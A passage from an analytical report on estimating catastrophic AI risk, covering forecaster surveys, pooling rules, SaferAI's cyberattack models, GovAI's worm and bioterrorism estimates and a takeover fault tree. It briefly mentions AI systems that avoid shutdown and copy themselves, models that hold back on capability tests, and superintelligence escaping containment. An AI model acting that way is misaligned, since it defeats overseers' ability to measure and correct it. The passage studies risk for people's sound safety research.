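On held-out questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones but had lower calibration scores. An engineer who needs a usable estimate of a leak rate might accept that tradeoff. It is less attractive for catastrophic risk, because the tail that a narrower distribution cuts off may contain most of the expected harm.

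There are also no good seed questions for AI catastrophe. An analyst can ask experts about past benchmark scores or cyberattacks, but nobody has shown that people who do well on these questions are better at estimating the chance of extinction.

### Combining two very different numbers

In 2023 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed sharply about AI. At the start, the median skeptic gave a probability of 0.001 that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median member of the concerned group gave 0.25. It is unclear what single number should represent both groups.

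The arithmetic mean is (0.001 + 0.25)/2, or about 12.6%. The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds here are about 0.001 and 0.333. The square root of their product is 0.0183, which converts back to a probability of about 1.8%. The two results differ by a factor of seven.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one camp is right and the other wrong but can't tell which. That person should act on half of 25% plus half of 0.1%, or about 12.6%. The low estimate hardly affects the mean. If the skeptics had given one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the mean would have fallen only to 12.5%.

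With the geometric mean of odds, the same change takes the result from 1.8% to 0.06%, and a single answer of zero takes it to zero. This rule suits someone who thinks that both camps are reading the same evidence with error, and that a reading ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. If both camps learn something that quadruples their odds, the pooled odds also quadruple, so it doesn't matter whether they pool before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 36% and updating first gives 29%. However, the arithmetic mean ensures that the pooled probabilities for separate causes of a catastrophe add up to the pooled probability of the catastrophe, which is not generally true of the geometric rule.

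Both rules give a result between the two estimates, which is wrong if the forecasters have independent evidence. Two doctors who each suspect the same disease because of different symptoms should together be more confident than either would be alone.

Large panels mostly report the median, which keeps one extreme answer from dominating but is unstable when a panel splits into two camps. If all 11 skeptics said 0.1% and all 11 concerned participants said 25%, one person changing sides would move the median to 0.1% or 25%, depending on the direction of the switch. For estimating expected damage, the arithmetic mean is probably the best of the three when there is no way to tell which camp is right. Readers still learn more from both camps' numbers than from any average of them, and some methods keep the range of answers instead of combining them.

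### What the main studies found

The largest exercise in debating such numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people forecast in four stages, first alone and then in teams, with incentives to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant fields. The rest were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

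*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The XPT counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

The 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants was a follow-up. A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same pool repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes,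 and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs a much broader survey of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It collected the answers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

| Study | Event | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Specialists 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
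| XPT, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Specialists 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Skeptics and concerned, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned 20%, skeptics 0.12% (after discussion) |
| Biological risk, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000, yearly risk | Specialists 0.3%, or 1.5% given certain AI capabilities |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
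| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | AI researchers 10% |

Most of these rows measure different things. Permanent disempowerment could happen without anyone dying, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive.

The XPT and LEAP questions are similar enough to compare. The XPT's specialists gave a probability of 12% in 2022. LEAP's experts gave a lower one in 2026, even assuming rapid progress, although AI had advanced faster since 2022 than the XPT's participants expected. The most likely explanation is that the panels contain different people. More than half of the experts in LEAP's second survey were economists or researchers at policy think tanks.

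In the biological study, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% was conditional on AI having several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but testers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The specialists also estimated that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together reduce the risk to about 0.4%.

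It doesn't follow that the yearly risk had become 1.5%, because the condition for that estimate included other capabilities. A forecaster who learns that a model passed the test five years early also has reason to reconsider how fast AI is improving and how much the test has to do with making a pathogen.

In LEAP's forecasts, the institute describes the move from slow to rapid AI progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the figures for 2050 (1% and 5%) and 2100 (2% and 10%), but for 2030 the experts gave 0.08% and 1%, a ratio of more than 12. These ratios don't isolate the effect of AI progress, because a world with rapid progress probably also differs in its politics and its spending on safety.

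### How much depends on the wording

The Delphi panel's estimates seem to contradict LEAP's. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and put about a quarter of that probability, or roughly 16%, before 2031. The Delphi experts gave *each* of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing around a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The risks surely overlap, but the overlap would have to be almost complete to fit LEAP's 16%.

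The estimates must differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi list included inequality and environmental harm, which can cost $100 billion without any event that can be dated. People who rate 24 risks one after another may also give each one a sizeable probability without adding them up.

The AI Impacts survey contains a well-known example of the same problem. It asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it will be possible to automate every occupation. These two events are very nearly the same, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that their median dates were more than 69 years apart in the 2023 survey. In the latest round they were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*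 (2026), a Hungarian press report.

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different wordings of its questions about extinction. Its *FAQ* reports that in 2023 all three wordings produced a median of 5% or 10%, which suggests that small changes of wording matter little. But all three asked for a percentage, and the format of the answer matters most. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critical forum post, cites an earlier survey in which the institute asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they were asked for odds of "1 in X".

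Few people have beliefs precise enough to support either number. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the smallest reasonable answer, so 5% seems small. The same probability, written as 1 in 20, seems far too high on a scale that mentions millions. Specialists may be less suggestible than the public, but if they answer 5% or 10% when asked for a percentage, that doesn't show they would reject 0.1%.

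The same forum post also pointed out a mistake in how the institute presented LEAP's first results. The institute had reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to wrongly call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the report, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

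### Who answers

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its latest survey and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that, with all three wordings of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, the share of all invited researchers who would say 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. The real bias is surely much smaller than this range allows, but its direction is unclear, because people who worry about AI and people who are tired of hearing about doom both have a reason to reply.

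Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer because he thought they took the existential-risk point of view for granted. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies publish less than they used to.

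Self-selection can have an enormous effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, against 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. (Language models tend to agree with the more recent researchers: *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 of them, though models trained on people's writing are hardly independent witnesses.)

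Between 2023 and the latest survey, the researchers' median doubled from 5% to 10%. Opinion probably changed less than that suggests, because the mean only rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Since 51% of respondents answered 10% or above, the combined median would have been below 10% if two in a hundred had answered lower.

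### Whether discussion brought people together

The XPT gave its participants four months, teammates from the other group and cash prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups still did not converge in most categories of risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. Over two months, the skeptics' median estimate went from 0.1% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best questions was whether outside evaluators would conclude that an AI system could gather resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close about one percentage point of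 the 20-point gap between the groups.

The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. The median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30% among skeptics and 40% among concerned participants. The skeptics also thought AI could do serious harm, but they mostly expected the world to change more slowly and doubted that the harm would be so extreme so soon.

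A company called Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to language models helps people do laboratory work in biology, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the outcome. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 when they saw the results, and the range of estimates narrowed notably. The forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, so the narrowing can't be attributed to the trial alone, but seeing other people's forecasts had not been enough to bring estimates together in the XPT.

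### Which forecasts anyone has been able to score

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

The groups did not forecast AI equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

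| Benchmark | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The same general improvement in language models raised all three scores, so the results aren't independent. It is safer to treat them as one surprise that favors the specialists by a factor of two or three. Treating them as independent, by multiplying together the ratios of the probabilities in each row, would give a factor of 17.

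Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial more accurately than either biosecurity or virology experts. They may tend to expect little change, which would explain why they did badly at predicting benchmarks but well on the trial, whose results led most people to lower their estimates of the danger. If so, the same tendency may partly explain their low probabilities for AI catastrophe. The specialists' figures may be biased too, since people who choose to study a danger are likely to have taken it seriously already.

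The experts have continued to underestimate AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert forecast was substantially too low. This is a reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress column of LEAP's forecasts, but it isn't evidence for or against the 10% figure in that column.

More forecasts will be scored as outcomes become known. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and the FBI will publish the actual figure. Even when the outcome is known, the exact wording of a question can decide who was right. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. LEAP had asked when a major government would restrict a model's release,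 and the directive did not count because the models had already been released.

The estimates that matter most will never be usefully scored. The skeptics gave a 99.88% probability to reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80%, so that outcome would favor the skeptics by a factor of only 1.25. Someone who thought the two groups equally credible in 2023 would then, after 77 years, put 56% credence in the skeptics. A catastrophe would favor the concerned group by a factor of more than 160, but there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

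Estimates of yearly risk are no easier to check. It would take about 190 years without a large human-caused epidemic to favor a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by ten to one. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but it will change.

For some distant questions, the XPT rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, as a substitute for scoring them against the outcome. This gives them a reason to think hard, but it rewards them for finding the consensus, which could be wrong.

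Conditional forecasts are even harder to check, because only one of the two conditions can come true. The biological study's most useful result was its comparison of the risk with and without certain AI capabilities. Since models now have at least one of those capabilities, nobody will observe how many epidemics would have occurred in 2028 without it.

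## Models that turn capability tests into estimates of misuse harm

Most of the surveys in the previous section asked people for the probability of a whole catastrophe. An analyst can instead ask smaller questions, such as how many criminal groups would attempt a given attack if they had an AI system able to solve a particular test problem, and use the answers to calculate the harm. When a test score rises, a developer could then estimate the added harm in dollars or deaths.

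The most detailed attempt so far is a six-step method that researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published in December 2025. They choose scenarios, break each one into risk factors, estimate the baseline risk without AI, pick test scores as indicators, estimate how AI at each score would change the factors, and combine everything into a distribution of yearly damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

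### Estimating cyberattacks without AI

Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by its attacker, its target and its type of attack. For cybercrime, standard lists of all three produce 560 combinations. The team removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded defense systems, favored attacks with a long record, and kept nine. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, because AI might let attackers take on larger targets.

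Every scenario has the usual four factors for misuse (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage). The team breaks down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types of step. The calculation includes a step only if failing at it would stop the attack.

Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a relevant test, but splitting a broad question into narrow ones can leave out part of the risk. For example, someone who estimates how often a state agency gets into a network can draw on experience of every route the agency might use. If they instead estimate only three particular routes, they leave out the others.

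The baseline is the risk if attackers had no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test problem. Most of the data for it cover the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. The data have large gaps. Attackers publish little about their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks, so figures for the success rate of a single step are rare. An expert reviewed each baseline, and the team usually accepted the changes the expert proposed.

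To check whether such a review catches errors, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. It warned the reviewer that some values might be false, but didn't tell him which. He objected to all three. The team had raised one best guess from 50% to 85%, which he called "probably a little high", suggesting 60% instead. His figure was closer to the original, but his objection was mild for a 35-point increase, and a reviewer who hadn't been warned might have accepted the altered estimate.

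### Linking test scores to risk factors

The method uses benchmark scores as its key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that give indirect evidence about a factor. The team looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs in which companies pay outsiders to find them. Both had tasks that no AI system could yet solve, and both score answers by fixed rules, so results can be compared from year to year.

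The team then ranked the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, it used how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no such measure, so a language model ranked the tasks in four ways, and the team merged the rankings and had an expert check part of the result. The team picked five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. For each task, experts suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten. They then estimate what the risk factor would be if attackers had that system.

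For a scenario with ten factors and five levels of AI, each expert has to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol and covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The exercise took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000, even though the team skipped factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%, where AI could add little.

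For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of the experts. They gave it five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist who runs simulated attacks on large companies. Under each profile, the language model worked through what a test problem requires, proposed a range, criticized its own answer and gave a final estimate. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

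### The network that connects the estimates

A Bayesian network turns the experts' answers into a risk estimate. The network is a diagram with an arrow to each variable from every variable it depends on. Each variable also has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values those other variables can take. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of a particular combination of outcomes.

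In an invented example, an attack has three steps and one attacker in ten is skilled. Skilled attackers pass each step 90% of the time, and the rest pass it 30% of the time. For a given level of skill, the steps are independent. The diagram has one variable for skill, with an arrow to each step.

The chance of passing the first step is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 36%. A quarter of the attackers who pass it are skilled, so 45% of them pass the second step. Half of those who pass both are skilled, so 60% of them pass the third. The chance of passing all three follows from the product rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

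P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2)

| How the analyst estimates each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the others | 36% | 36% | 36% | 4.7% |
| Given success at the step before | 36% | 45% | 45% | 7.3% |
| Given success at all earlier steps | 36% | 45% | 60% | 9.7% |

The network also reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Ten steps that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible combinations, so a complete table would need 1,023 separate probabilities. A network in which skill is the only link between the steps needs 21.

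In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark score is the top variable, with arrows to the factors that depend on it. Once an analyst sets the score, every factor has a distribution. Each scenario fixes the attacker's general skill level instead of treating it as a variable. The experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. Murray and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to taking all the earlier steps into account, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. This is right if nobody can pass a step without having passed every earlier one. But they also allow the steps to be listed in a different order from the one attackers follow, in which case the shortcut may give the middle row of the table instead of the bottom one.

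Some steps offer alternatives. If an attacker can try two independent routes in the same attack, with chances *A* and *B*, the chance that at least one works is

*A* + *B* − *AB*

If two independent routes have success chances of 30% and 20%, and attackers can try both, the chance that at least one works is 44%. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance of success is an average of the two, weighted by how often attackers choose each, so it is 25% if they choose them equally often. If attackers need both routes to work, the chance is 6%.

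The team also converts each expert's range into a distribution. It treats the expert's best guess as the peak of the curve, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the value they find most likely, not the average. It then fits the curve to the range numerically, using a beta distribution for a probability and a PERT distribution for a quantity. The PERT extends above the expert's highest plausible value, because the expert is not certain that the true value lies below it. Suppose an expert's best guess is that a gang makes 50 attempts a year, with a 90% chance that the number is between 20 and 80 and a 5% chance on each side. The fitted PERT runs from about 2 to about 98.

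Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves. In each round it picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's curves, because someone who expects AI to be very useful to criminals will probably give high numbers throughout. For instance, one expert might expect 10 attackers with a 1% chance of success each, and another might expect 100 with a 10% chance. If every attacker tries once, drawing both factors from the same expert gives an average of about 5 successes. Picking an expert at random for each factor would sometimes pair one expert's number of attackers with the other's chance of success, and the average would drop to about 3.

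Every expert gets the same weight, even if their estimates are far from the others'. The team checked whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so at least some outliers were confident in their estimates.

### Results for October 2025

The team compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025, which solved just over half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. AI raised expected yearly damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. It lowered expected damage in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. A hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised the estimates much further.

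The team divided the increase among the four factors using Shapley values, a game-theory method for splitting a joint result among its contributors. When factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, damage would rise eightfold, with a third of the increase credited to the number of attackers and two-thirds to the chance of success. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The language model's explanations included the point that more attempts raise the risk of arrest.

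Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks deserve attention first.

The two decreases show why even relative results need care. Current AI tools could plausibly mislead expert attackers and slow them down, as the language model's explanations suggest, but the team also found another cause. Where the baseline range was wide and lopsided, the language model often gave a much narrower and more even one, which lowers the mean. For example, a baseline ransom payment with a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 200 has a PERT mean of 41. If the estimate with AI has a minimum of 8, a most likely value of 12 and a maximum of 20, the mean falls to 13 even though the most likely value has risen. The same effect could have made some of the seven increases too small,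 so a scenario might rank below another only because its baseline was more lopsided.

The largest increase, for phishing, has a different weakness, because phishing depends on deceiving people and neither benchmark tests that. The estimate assumes that an AI system that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws is also good at writing convincing emails. This is a reasonable guess about general-purpose models, but the test scores provide little evidence for it.

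### Language models as estimators

Only the ransomware scenario had estimates from both experts and the language model. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

Differences like that compound, so if the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the product would be about 1/37 as large. When the team compared total risk, the experts' estimate of the increase was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. If the experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably far too low.

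The experts may not be right. In their distribution of total risk, a minority of very high draws raises the mean above three-quarters of the simulated values. With only nine experts, those draws may come largely from one or two people. In an earlier comparison, the language model agreed closely with the more cautious of two groups of human experts, which is weak support for either side.

The language model also made errors of logic. It sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although the instructions said that an AI system able to solve the harder task could solve the easier one too. The human experts made errors as well. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

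Agreement among the five profiles is poor evidence because they all come from one language model. Their estimates varied less than those of the nine experts, and a second round did not improve them. The experts became less certain as they moved from existing AI to AI that could solve every task, which makes sense because nobody had seen such a system. The language model's uncertainty did not follow this pattern.

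Using language models to make the estimates is attractive because they cost less than people. Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, and at $10,000 and eight weeks per scenario, few organizations would pay people to make them all, let alone repeat them whenever AI improves. One sensible approach would be to use a language model for a first pass and then pay experts to estimate the quantities where disagreement is largest.

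### Where the design could mislead

Murray and colleagues set the chance of success by an unlisted route to zero. This hardly matters for a step that attackers nearly always pass, but it can matter a lot for a difficult one. If the listed routes work 2% of the time and unlisted ones would add another 2%, the true chance of the whole attack is double the estimate. AI could also make previously unused routes practical. The omission would then lower the estimate with AI more than the baseline estimate, which understates the uplift. For an entirely new kind of attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, so the estimated risk stays zero whatever multiplier is applied.

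The model only partly accounts for the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Experts estimate the number of attackers separately for each level of AI, so they can allow for criminals joining in because AI makes an attack more profitable. But the simulation draws the two factors independently from an expert's ranges, even though the number of attackers should be near the top of its range when the chance of success is at the top of its own. Picking one expert at a time preserves the differences between experts but doesn't connect the factors within one expert's answers.

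The team also held defenses constant because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for the first months after a new capability appears, but it becomes less plausible over several years. The team further assumed that attackers can use the AI system without safeguards, because determined users could get around them. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while ignoring unlisted routes lowers them, so it is hard to tell whether the totals are too high or too low.

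The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about an average, so the simulation doesn't produce statements such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", which Murray and colleagues want the method to support. Suppose an attack were known to happen once in 20 years on average and to cost $10 billion. Expected damage would be exactly $0.5 billion a year, and the simulation would give a zero probability of damages above $1 billion. But damages would exceed that amount in about one year in 20. Producing the intended statements would require a simulation with two loops, one that samples the uncertain averages and one that samples what happens in a given year.

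The October 2025 setting also no longer describes the best AI. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that AI became dramatically better at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An analyst can raise the setting, but only to the level of the hardest task in the benchmarks. Two AI systems that solve every task in both benchmarks therefore receive the same risk estimate, even if their abilities differ greatly.

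A score can also understate an AI system's ability if the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out or the system held back. Such an error would lower all nine estimates. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if they included it.

In 2026 the SaferAI team said the main limitation of its current approach was probably its reliance on two benchmarks. It is working to add other indicators, including attacks on simulated networks, transcripts of AI systems at work and records of incidents. The team has also begun to extend the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is taking a more qualitative approach to the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

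The team had not yet compared its models with real incident data, though some of their predictions are testable. One model predicts that once AI solves all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang that both steals and encrypts data will attack much more often, enough for security companies to notice. If attacks per gang did not rise, that would cast serious doubt on the model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because defenses, criminal markets and several AI systems all change at the same time.

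### Asking for the total instead

It might be better to ask experts directly how much damage a given AI system would cause in a year, instead of estimating the components of the harm separately. The experts could account for criminals who move to whatever is most profitable and for companies that improve their security after heavy losses. They could also use everything they know about the AI system instead of just two test scores.

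SaferAI's researchers reply that experts who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, and that a single overall estimate doesn't show which factor to work on. They also cite a textbook on elicitation with evidence from the 1980s and 1990s that favors asking about parts, though nobody knows whether this applies to AI. But asking about parts can also hide differences between experts. If experts agree on every part and still disagree on the overall estimate, they disagree about how the parts fit together, and an analyst who imposes one formula hides that disagreement.

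Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked both kinds of question about computer worms that destroy or encrypt data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The two worst, WannaCry and NotPetya, both struck in 2017, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that they caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that had leaked within the previous two months. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle for would-be attackers is developing an exploit of that quality, since the 2017 attackers evidently managed everything else.

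In the survey's scenario for AI uplift, a study finds that 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers with access to AI can develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. The survey assumes by default that anyone can download the AI system and that it has no safeguards.

The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, the probability *p* of an attack within a year is the probability of being able to launch one times the probability of being willing to. The expected damage from the first major attack is then

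[1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack

In an invented example, if every class has a 4% probability and an attack costs $10 billion, the expected damage is $1.8 billion a year. If AI raises the probability for individual hackers to 30%, that rises to $4.1 billion. The model stops at the first attack because that attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti had no good way to model either.

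The multiplication can underestimate the risk when a class is large. Suppose a quarter of the hackers in a class are capable. If exactly one hacker is willing to attack, the chance that this hacker is capable is 25%. If ten are willing, the chance that at least one is capable is 94%, yet the formula still gives 25%. Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity that everyone in a class is equally capable, which doesn't fit a scenario in which only a quarter are. SaferAI's method has a separate factor for the number of attackers, and Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect including one might have been better.

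With the survey's estimates and the paper's own damage figures as inputs, the model implies that the AI uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack. When respondents were asked about damage directly, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled with the uplift. Their median estimate of total damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The two methods agree about as well as could be expected, given that the model counts only the first attack.

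The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, 13 of them superforecasters, and the second wave included four cybersecurity experts. All the respondents had read a shortened version of the report, without its probabilities. They broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed considerably about the willingness of states and the ability of mid-level attackers. Their errors on the parts may have cancelled out, or they may have chosen a total that seemed reasonable and paid less attention to the parts.

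The respondents' median estimates also suggested that the risk would be reduced by safeguards on an AI system that stays under its developer's control, and by giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before a public release. The respondents disagreed widely about how much these measures would help.

AI has advanced faster than the respondents expected. The median expert thought it would reach the assumed level of uplift in 2031, and the median superforecaster thought 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative. They don't think AI has met their condition, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would.

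### Biological weapons

In biology, the most important test results show what people can do in a laboratory with AI's help. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti, assumes a finding that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It also assumes a significant result in a study of the operational side of an attack. Righetti uses case studies of past attacks, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events to estimate that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

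The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Dividing the deaths by the 0.5 percentage point increase in probability gives an average of about 2 million deaths per epidemic, and dividing the damage by the deaths gives $12 million per death. The yearly figure is an average, and more than 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic. It also depends as much on the assumed severity as on the probability. If the average epidemic killed 200,000 people, the same increase in probability would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year.

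Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, with high uncertainty, but seeing the report's estimate may have influenced theirs. The sixfold increase is also close to the fivefold increase in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, but Righetti also co-authored that study, and it covered a broader range of epidemics and a different set of AI capabilities.

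Misuse risk is harder to estimate in biology than in cybercrime because there are far fewer attacks to count. Ransomware attacks are frequent enough to leave a record, though an incomplete one. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to uncertain biological data, results that vary from place to place, and laboratory skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. These make it hard to measure how much AI helps and to set a credible baseline. An error in the baseline changes the result proportionally. If the yearly risk without AI were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and AI still raised it sixfold, the expected toll would be about 1,000 additional deaths a year instead of 10,000.

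## Step-by-step estimates of AI takeover and extinction

Estimates of cyberattacks and bioterrorism can start from a baseline of past attacks. An AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control of the world from people, has never happened, so it has no baseline. To estimate its probability, people usually describe a chain of events that would end in a takeover, estimate how likely each event is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The cyberattack models combine the steps of an attack in the same way, but for a takeover every probability is somebody's judgment.

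### Maps without numbers

In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published an early structural model, a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people in every respect). In their main pathway, an AI system improves itself until it is superintelligent, people fail to contain it, and it acts harmfully. They took the structure from published arguments and added measures that might make these events less likely. They offered the tree as a foundation for later calculations and did not estimate the total risk. There are no records of self-improving AI systems escaping containment from which to estimate probabilities, as reactor engineers could do with records of pumps that failed to start.

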